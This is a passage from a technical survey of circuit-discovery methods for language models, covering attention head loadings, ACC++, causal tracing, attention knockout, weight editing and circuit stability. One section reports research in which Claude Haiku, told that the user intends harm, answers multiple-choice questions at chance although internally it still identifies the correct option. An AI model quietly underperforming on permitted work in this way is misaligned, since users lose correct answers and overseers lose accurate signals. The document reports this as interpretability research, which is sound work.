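An attribution graph usually suggests which key and query positions to use, which leaves only the attention head to choose. An edge between two token positions starts at the key position and ends at the query position. In the Sally example, the key position is the first "Sally" and the query position is the second "Aunt".

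A high attention weight isn't enough, because the head may write something that the target doesn't use. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a "head loading" for each edge, which is the head's contribution to that edge:

loading = a_s a_t (f_tᵀ W_O W_V f_s) × A(i, j)

Here s is the source feature at position j, t is the target feature at position i, and A(i, j) is the attention weight. The loading is zero if the head doesn't attend to the source, or if what it copies doesn't affect the target feature.

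This works only when the two features are in adjacent layers. If ten layers of 12 heads lie between them, a signal can pass through any one head or skip them all at each layer, so there are 13¹⁰ (about 138 billion) possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by using residual stream features at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer. But edges through MLP blocks, which are linear with transcoders, then become nonlinear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

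Even between adjacent layers, several heads may share an edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces this sharing by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90% of an edge, on average. The resulting circuit describes the retrained model rather than the original GPT-2.

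A researcher without an attribution graph can patch heads one at a time, or rank them by their attention between two positions, as Luger and colleagues do. It is best not to pick the positions only by which words look relevant. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head attending from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

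*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool for one open model, Qwen3-1.7B, that lists the strongest query and key features and their pairs. The tool replaces the model's attention layers with trained sparse units, so the pairs explain where those units attend, which may differ from where the original heads attend.

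### Why the model looked at "Sally"

In the Sally example, a small group of heads carries the name to the second "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues found that these heads' attention scores combine a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they chose the heads with high loadings, between 3% and 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features only from those heads' key inputs. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

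They had to change so many heads partly because other heads compensated for the change. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect.

A second set of scores, for heads attending from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt", shows how "Sally" came to carry the information that it was an aunt's name. The main feature pair consists of a "first name" feature on the query side and a feature for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. If a text contains several titles, the head should presumably attend to the nearest, but Kamath and colleagues did not study the effect of position.

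In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from either answer led to similar features on "banana", which couldn't explain the difference. The difference was in which heads carried the edges. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query inputs of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

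### How the model picked 1945

In the multiple-choice example, the heads fetch the letter by matching a "correct answer" feature on the 1945 option with a query feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads' query biases also favour correct answers, even in other contexts. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C, and they regard the results as confirming it.

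The attention score explains why the heads attend to 1945, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The "correct answer" features get their input from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, and error nodes hide most of the input from the question.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later used this starting point to study wrong answers, and presents its results as preliminary. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in the experiment. When the prompt began with a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model could usually still identify the right answer internally.

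The change appeared in the attention scores, where a query feature for refusing and redirecting a request interacted negatively with key features for harmful content. Its interaction with one of these was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs, while its interaction with the "correct answer" features was negligible. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the query inputs of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the effect passes through attention.

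The results on the key side are less clear. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but making the right option look less harmful didn't reliably help, even though either change should move attention towards the right option in a softmax between the two. Other features, or the parts of the activations that the features don't capture, probably also contribute.

The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* raises a more basic objection to the "correct answer" feature. If the question comes after the options, no token in an option can depend on the question, so a feature there can't mark the correct answer. Yet the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model got 91.8% of easy science questions right in this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. The heads with the largest direct effects on the answer were nearly the same in both orders.

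This shows that the feature can't be the only mechanism, but it may still play a role when the question comes first. The same head can respond to different pairs of features. With the question last, for example, the query might carry the answer and match it against the content of each option. Splitting the scores on both kinds of prompt would show whether this happens.

Luger and colleagues' later study of one of Haiku's answer-selection heads makes such flexibility plausible. None of the texts that most activated the head were multiple-choice questions. The head also seemed to find relevant content in dialogues and sentiment classification examples, using different features each time. A name such as "answer-selection head" may therefore reflect the researcher's prompts more than the head's general function.

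### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain attention without a sparse autoencoder or a contrast prompt. Their method, ACC++, takes its directions from the head's own weights. A singular value decomposition writes the query-key matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, so score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x(i)) (v_k · x(j))

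Each query direction u_k interacts with just one key direction v_k, which removes the cross terms. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. To explain why a head attends from i to j, the method proceeds in four steps:

1. Select the head and the two positions.
2. Split the residual stream at position i into the outputs of earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each u_k. For head 9.9 this gives about 7,500 candidate signals, each from one component in one direction.
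4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.

A second search uses the v_k to find signals on the key side, and removes each candidate from all the competing positions.

Step 4 accounts for the softmax by using integrated gradients, raising all scores from zero to their actual values, so a signal that raises every score equally gets no credit. In the Sally and Tom example, the same rule divides the rise in Sally's weight from 0.5 to 0.92 among the pairs. The match between "Aunt" and "name of an aunt" gets 0.35, the small cross term gets 0.07, and the largest pair gets nothing.

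The threshold is k/d, where d is the number of positions available to attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. At the end of the 14-token prompt about Mary and John, k = 2.5 gives a threshold of 0.18. If a name mover gives Mary a weight of 0.59, the method removes signals until that weight is below 0.18. A lower k produces larger graphs. Franco and colleagues chose this rule by looking at typical attention weights.

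To build a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that write directly to the answer's logit, explains the attention of each head among them, and repeats the process on the heads it finds. The trace begins at the output and continues from attention scores, much like the name circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. One forward pass supplies all the activations. The trace stops at any MLP block that wrote a signal, because the method doesn't look for what caused the block's output.

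On the name task in GPT-2 small, the graphs averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for the previous version of the method. The smaller graphs still meet the attention threshold because they are built to. Ablating the selected signals affected task performance much more than ablating random ones, which is better evidence for the graphs than meeting the threshold.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions fitted the signal's strongest contexts significantly better than random contexts, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A singular direction need not correspond to one concept. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to split the same space into interpretable parts.

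### Families of prompts in the name task

Because ACC++ needs only one forward pass per prompt, Franco and colleagues could trace a circuit for each of many name-task prompts and group similar circuits. The prompts had 15 wordings and two name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, while in Pythia-160M they split mainly by wording. In a multilingual model, they split by name order first and then by language.

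Both of GPT-2 small's groups use head 9.9, but with different query inputs. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token, so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, as Mary does in the running example, the descriptions are vaguer and refer to repeated or parallel structure.

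Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for the two name orders. They show convincingly that the signals differ, but a single mechanism is a simpler explanation. It would also produce different signals, because the position signal from the S-inhibition heads, which include 8.6, changes with the order of the names. The signals to head 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity between the two groups, as one would expect if they were opposite values of the same variable.

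Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They found 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different edges but worked on each other's prompts. In every model above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The edges connect whole components, so the result doesn't rule out differences in the signals an edge carries.

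Wang and colleagues' patching experiments also suggest that a single mechanism underlies this part of the circuit. Their fitted formula predicts that copying the signal from one name order into the other makes the model prefer the wrong name. A signal from an unrelated mechanism would probably have little systematic effect.

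## Starting from the input

A trace can also run forwards from the prompt, whereas all the traces so far have run backwards from the output or from a point inside the model. The researcher picks a token or an early feature, finds the components that read it, then finds the components that read their outputs, and continues towards the model's output. This shows what the model does with one piece of the input, whether or not that piece affects a particular answer.

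### One network, two directions

An invented network with three layers of weights shows how the two directions differ. Its inputs are s, for the second "John" in the name task, and m, for "Mary". Its outputs are T, the logit difference between Mary and John, and U, the logit of an unrelated token. Every connection is linear:

- Layer 1: A = 2s, B = 3s and C = 4m
- Layer 2: D = 2A + C and E = 2B
- Layer 3: T = D and U = E

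A forward trace from s measures how much each node changes when s rises by 1. A backward trace from T measures how much T changes when each node rises by 1.

| Node | Effect of s on the node | Effect of the node on T | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The forward trace keeps A, B, D and E because all four use the input. E has the largest score but has no effect on T. The backward trace keeps A, C and D because all three reach the target, although C carries nothing from s. Only A and D lie on the path from s to T, and the product for each is 4, which equals the total effect of s on T.

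Both traces read the same matrix of total effects, called the Jacobian:

| | s | m |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 4 |
| U | 6 | 0 |

The forward trace gives the column for s, and the backward trace gives the row for T. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, explains that each forward pass of differentiation yields one column, the effect of a single input on every output. A backward pass yields one row, and *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) notes that this makes it efficient for functions with many inputs and few outputs. Circuit discovery usually has one target and thousands of components, so a backward trace takes less compute. A forward trace takes less when there is one token and many possible targets.

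A component can affect a path without being on it. A forward trace from "Mary" reaches the name movers, which copy the name, but would largely miss the S-inhibition heads. Those heads read the second "John", and without their signal the name movers would attend less to "Mary".

### Following a token or an early feature

With transcoder features, the edge formula a_s × (d_s · e_t) works in both directions. A backward trace fixes the later feature t and finds the features that activate it, while a forward trace fixes the earlier feature s and finds those that take input from it. A later feature can take input from s and still stay off. For example, if s contributes 2 to a feature with a threshold of 3, that feature needs another input to activate.

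*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) follows a whole token by treating each position's vector as a weighted mixture of the previous layer's vectors. Multiplying the layers' matrices of these weights gives each token's share of every later position. If position 5 takes 0.3 of its vector from position 2 in one layer, and position 8 takes 0.5 of its vector from position 5 in the next, then position 2 has a share of 0.15 at position 8 by that route. These shares show where the token's information could have gone. The method combines them with each position's effect on the answer's logit to find the token's contribution to the answer.

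Forward and backward traces also tend to favour different layers. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 sparse autoencoder features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its output direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes the highest-ranked token on the list.

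In the first half of the model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One layer-8 feature that responds to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature with a low output score may still affect the answer through later features, without promoting any token on its own list.

Such indirect effects may be common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that about a quarter of a model's components play some part in predictions but never rank near the top for any prediction. Many of these components drive others that write to the output, so a ranking by direct contribution misses them. This is a reason to look upstream, but it doesn't require a forward trace. A backward trace can find the same components at its second step, which identifies the inputs to the components that write most strongly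 to the output.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, an early method for language models that starts from the input, to look for where a model recalls facts. Causal tracing is a kind of denoising that corrupts only the subject of a sentence. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored the clean state at one layer and token at a time and recorded how far the probability recovered. Although the method starts from an input, it still needs an output to score the result.

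Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. States near the output at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the model predicts the answer from them. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

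To see what uses the restored state, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the later MLP blocks at that token frozen at their noisy values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring one in a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. The early states therefore seem to act through the MLP blocks in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the last token.

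Later work supports only part of this account. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early and late sites in four models. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more than MLP blocks at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda had also shown that the peak in GPT-2 XL almost disappears when the corruption replaces tokens instead of adding noise.

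### Attention knockout

Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer, but not when their information reaches the last token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this timing in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention between positions. They set the attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gave those connections zero weight.

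"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the subject is "Beats Music" and the answer is "Apple". The experiment stopped the last position from attending to the subject in a group of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and repeated this for groups throughout the model. In the middle-to-upper layers, this reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation, "is owned by", before information about the subject.

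Geva and colleagues also examined what the subject's last token contains by converting its residual stream into a ranking of tokens. By the middle-to-upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Further interventions suggested that this information comes mainly from the early MLP blocks and that later attention heads extract the requested attribute.

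*Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout on English and non-English prompts and found large drops in layers 10 to 20 for both. The method tests only direct connections, so it would miss information that travels through another token. Blocking a connection also raises the weights on the remaining positions. If a head gives the subject a weight of 0.6, blocking that connection multiplies every other weight by 2.5, and some of the drop may come from the extra input from those other positions.

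### What a successful edit shows

Meng and colleagues supported their account with ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

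ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found tracing to be a similarly poor predictor of success with other editing methods. They also designed an edit that resembles causal tracing more closely because it makes the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing did help predict the success of this edit, though the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

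Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raise a more general problem. They used linear probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the likely location of truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the answers more truthful than the same kind of edit to random heads. But when they optimised the edits, random heads did just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well as the 16 chosen heads together. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

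A successful edit shows that a location can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that location to produce it. This doesn't refute causal tracing, which restores a value the model computed instead of searching for one that works. But causal tracing can't show that the weights in a layer are the only place where the model stores a fact.

### Circuit Fingerprints

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, feed the possible answers to the model as inputs. Their hypothesis is that a token processed on its own activates the pathways that would produce it as an output. The method has three main steps:

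1. Run "Paris" and "Rome" separately, and subtract their final residual streams to get an answer direction, Δr.
2. Run "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and subtract each component's outputs to get Δo_c.
3. Score each component by how far its contribution points along the answer direction:

S_c = (W_c Δo_c) · Δr / |Δr|

W_c is the matrix that writes the component's output to the residual stream. S_c covers only what the component writes directly, so a further calculation estimates how much each earlier component contributed to the queries, keys and values of later heads. The method needs no gradients, but it still searches backwards, passing importance from the last layer to the first.

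Saurez and colleagues tested it on the name task, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions. Each cell lists the circuit-model distance (CMD; 0 is best) for EAP, EAP-IG and Circuit Fingerprints, in that order.

| Model | Names | Agreement | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.09 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.05 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.09 |
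| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.05 / 0.13 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.07 |

Circuit Fingerprints did worse than EAP-IG in all 11 cases. It beat EAP in one, tied in three and did worse in seven, usually by a small margin. Saurez and colleagues attribute part of the gap to two simplifications in the method, which uses only the final token position and ignores normalisation. The scores are best compared within this table, because EAP's 0.05 for names in Qwen is much better than the 0.15 Mueller and colleagues measured.

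These results show that alignment is useful for finding circuits, but the causal evidence comes from the benchmark, which ablates everything outside the circuit. Alignment alone doesn't show causation. The three name movers, for example, write strongly in Mary's direction, but removing all of them barely changes the logit difference because backup heads take over. Scores computed from activations can even have the wrong sign. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by a coefficient of this kind and found that steering had the opposite effect for 21% to 50% of feature-task pairs, depending on the setting.

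The indirect scores also become unstable when contributions cancel, because they depend on each earlier component's share of the total signal reaching a later head. If two components contribute 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1 and their shares are 50 and −49.

Saurez and colleagues also steered the selected heads along the answer directions on 100 name-task prompts. The logit difference fell to −4.07, compared with −7.34 when they patched in activations from the contrast prompts. This confirms that the directions can change the answer, but given Wang and Veitch's results, the steering result is weak evidence that these heads normally produce it. Steering random heads would be a useful control.

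The method may also work for a simpler reason. GPT-2 uses the same vector to embed a token and to score it as a possible next token. The residual stream at "Paris" may still contain much of that vector, and components that align with it would then raise the logit of "Paris" directly. Replacing Δr with the difference between the two tokens' output vectors would test whether running the answers through the model adds anything.

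### Keeping only the paths that connect

A forward trace without a target is most useful when the researcher doesn't know which outputs depend on an input. The input might be an inserted sentence that changes the model's answers unpredictably, or a detail such as a person's gender that should make no difference. Once the researcher knows which output matters, adding that output as a target is better.

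Attribution patching already combines the two directions. Its score is (a_contrast − a_clean) · ∂T/∂a. If the prompts differ only in the chosen token, the first factor traces forward from that token and is zero for components that don't respond to it. The gradient traces backward from the target and is zero for components that don't affect it, although saturation can also make it nearly zero for some that do. In the linear example, changing s from 1 to 0 gives A and D a score of −4 each and every other node a score of zero. Changing "Mary" as well would bring C back into the circuit.

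*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou et al., 2024) combines the directions without gradients. The method splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then carries both parts forward to a target. The search begins with the model's output as the target, and the heads that contribute most become the next targets. On three standard tasks, its average score for recovering the heads in circuits found by hand was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, and it took seconds while ACDC took hours. But its rule for attention credits a source only when the source affects both the query and the key, so an S-inhibition head that changes only a name mover's query would get no credit for redirecting the name mover's attention.

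Hanna and colleagues found that choosing the top-scoring edges can leave nodes with no route from the input or to the output, even when the scores are good. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building circuits from complete paths. Its algorithm repeatedly takes the highest-scoring edge not yet in the circuit, finds the input-to-output path through it with the highest total score, and adds that path. The algorithm was tested on graph neural networks, which process data arranged as nodes and connections. On a network trained to find shortest paths, it reduced 18,240 edges to the ten that theory predicted.

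To use this method for a single token, the researcher would allow paths to start only at that token and end only at the target. They would also need to account for path length, which varies greatly in transformers, because adding up edge scores favours long paths. A path of ten edges scoring 0.2 each would score higher than a direct edge scoring 1.5.

Negative paths should stay in the circuit too. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which studied networks other than language models, found that the paths' absolute contributions added up to a median of 6.2 times the net output. Keeping only the positive paths would therefore greatly exaggerate the input's effect.

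The researcher can then test each remaining path with the path patching method of Wang and colleagues. In the linear example, giving D the value that A has when s is 0 should lower T by 4. Giving E the corresponding value of B should leave T unchanged.

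## Testing whether the circuit depends on the starting point

A circuit can pass every test on the prompts used to find it and still be quite different from the circuit that another reasonable starting point would give. To check for this, the researcher repeats the discovery from other starting points and compares the resulting circuits. The table lists the checks in the order to run them.

| Check | What a failure looks like |
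|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the discovery with another measure, another contrast, a paraphrase and a fresh random draw of prompts, changing one thing at a time | The circuit's size changes a lot, or the search no longer finds a circuit that works |
| 2. Compare the circuits' edges | Circuits from two conditions share far fewer edges than circuits from two draws of the same condition |
| 3. Run each circuit on the other's prompts | Each circuit works on its own prompts but not on the other's |
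| 4. Score each circuit with a measure that the search didn't use | The circuit does well on the search's measure and badly on the new one |
| 5. Compare each circuit with random circuits of the same size | The random circuits do nearly as well |

We can't learn much about how the model works from a difference in edges alone, because two different sets of edges can do the same job. Running each circuit on the other's prompts tests whether they do.

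### How much overlap to expect

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges the two circuits share by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 500 edges that share 400 have an index of 400/600, or 0.67. The index expected by chance depends on circuit size. If each circuit contains a fraction p of the model's edges, chosen at random, the index is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.015 for circuits with 3% of the edges and 0.54 for circuits with 70%.

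Seth and colleagues used their toolkit, CircuitKIT, to run EAP-IG on three random samples of prompts. Across six models and two tasks, the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. Much of this overlap is expected by chance, because the circuits kept 70% of the model's components, and random circuits of that size would reach 0.54.

A better baseline is the overlap between the circuits found from two random draws of the same kind of prompt. If two draws give an overlap index of 0.60, an index of 0.58 between two wordings is not evidence that the wording matters.

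*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats differences between draws as sampling error. An edge's average score over a dataset estimates its average over all prompts of that kind. Suppose the true average is 1 and scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 5. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.5, so one sample might easily give 0.6 and the next 1.4. If the threshold for keeping an edge is 1, the edge enters one circuit and not the other, although the model is the same.

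The researchers studied the name task, the war-years task and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To measure sampling error, they resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times and ran the full discovery procedure on each new dataset. They also varied the wording, the strength of the noise in the contrast, the averaging method and the discovery method (EAP or versions of EAP-IG). For each set of circuits, they measured overlap with the Jaccard index and how often a circuit's top prediction differed from the model's.

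They conclude that exact patching scores already vary widely between prompts, that EAP and EAP-IG add errors of their own, and that small changes in data or settings give very different circuits. But some of the variation may be real, because the model can use different edges on different prompts. A larger sample won't remove that part.

One remedy is to extract a circuit for each of many prompts and keep only the components that recur. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this with 1,000 prompts, keeping the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits.

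*Beyond Patching* averages at an earlier step. For each prompt, it averages the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases, then looks for directions that these averages share across prompts. A head scores highly if the gradients in its layer are consistent and the head accounts for much of what they share. The method needs no contrast prompt. On the name task in GPT-2 small, its ten top-ranked heads all belong to the circuit found by hand.

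Agreement with a known circuit doesn't show that the method's rankings are stable. Running the method on two separate sets of paraphrases and comparing the rankings would test this directly. Averaging over paraphrases can also hide a real effect of wording, because gradients with opposite signs cancel.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou and colleagues ran most of these checks on one task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. The contrast prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones. The rule is the same for any words, so they could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task.

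They used four bands of word frequency, with word lengths matched, and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three draws of prompts for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits were good by the usual standards. In models above 70 million parameters, each recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. All 75 did better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less.

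| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

In the largest model, a circuit for rare words and one for common words have an overlap index of about 0.37. Circuits from two draws within the same frequency band overlap hardly any more, so this index is not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. The difference between same-band and cross-band overlap is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but only slightly.

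The circuits have more in common than the last column might suggest. In the largest model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. However, edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear every time is too strict when the model has several interchangeable routes, because ACDC may keep a different one on each run.

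Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in only one condition, added them to the strict core, and measured accuracy in every condition. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 in the edges' own condition and by 0.733 in the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain in other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in the edges' own condition, whereas edges for a separate rare-word mechanism should have helped mainly with rare words.

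Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The team thinks this is because the rare-word circuits were slightly larger and contained most of the other circuits' edges. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the circuits aren't fully interchangeable, since some edges seem to matter only for rare words.

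They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. This adds little, because they report the result for the layer where copying worked best. That layer was late in the network, where the residual stream may already contain the answer, whichever mechanism computed it.

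Other methods and tasks gave similar results. EAP-IG, which did best on average on the MIB benchmark, found largely different edges, and at ACDC's circuit sizes its accuracy was only 2% to 15% in the four larger models. Even with enough extra edges to recover half of the model's accuracy, its circuits had an advantage of less than five percentage points in their own condition. For subject-verb agreement, a second set of 75 circuits again had a majority core that recovered nearly all of their accuracy. Rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models circuits now transferred better from common words to rare ones than the reverse, which fits the explanation based on size.

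### Edge-level and source-level scoring

These results depend on scoring exactly the edges that the search selected. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head 8.6 to the query input of head 9.9, and no other edge out of 8.6. Edge-level scoring lets the clean signal through on that edge alone, while source-level scoring lets it through on every edge out of 8.6, including those to heads 9.6 and 10.0. The source-level score therefore includes the effects of edges that aren't in the circuit.

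Makou and colleagues compared source-level and edge-level scoring on the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level scoring raised the accuracy of this core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. The core is an extreme case because it leaves out most of each circuit. The complete circuits in the largest model averaged 88% on their own prompts with edge-level scoring, so source-level scoring could have added at most 12 points.

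The choice therefore matters most for small or incomplete circuits. It also matters when two circuits contain the same heads but different edges, because source-level scoring can make them look identical.

### A control with two known mechanisms

The finding that all bands use one mechanism would mean little if the tests could not detect two. To check that they could, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, or ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training.

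Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The experimenters therefore knew before they searched for circuits that the two rules relied on different components in those six models.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. They gave the right answer 58% of the time on the other rule's prompts, versus 50% from guessing between the two rules' answers. Edges found for only one rule did not help on the other.

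So the tests can detect a clean division in a tiny model. Two mechanisms in a large pretrained model might overlap much more and be harder to tell apart. The word-frequency study has other limits that its authors acknowledge:

- It covers one model family, two tasks and one property of the input.
- It uses only three draws per condition, because finding 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.
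- The main transfer test could miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.
- Each edge joins whole components and covers every token position. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions, or for different features, without the tests detecting it.

One recommendation is to run circuit discovery at least three separate times per condition, or five times for models with a billion parameters or more, and keep the edges that appear in most runs.

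### Circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find circuits that were as different as possible. They used a learned mask to find one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty on the edges already in use:

penalty = λ · (1/|E|) · Σ p(e), summed over the edges of the first circuit

Here p(e) is the probability that the mask keeps edge e, |E| is the number of edges in the model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

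The first circuit, A, has 1,158 edges and the second, B, has 1,289. They share 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on all prompts when all edges outside it are set to zero. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks had Jaccard indices between 0.051 and 0.110 and accuracies of at least 91%.

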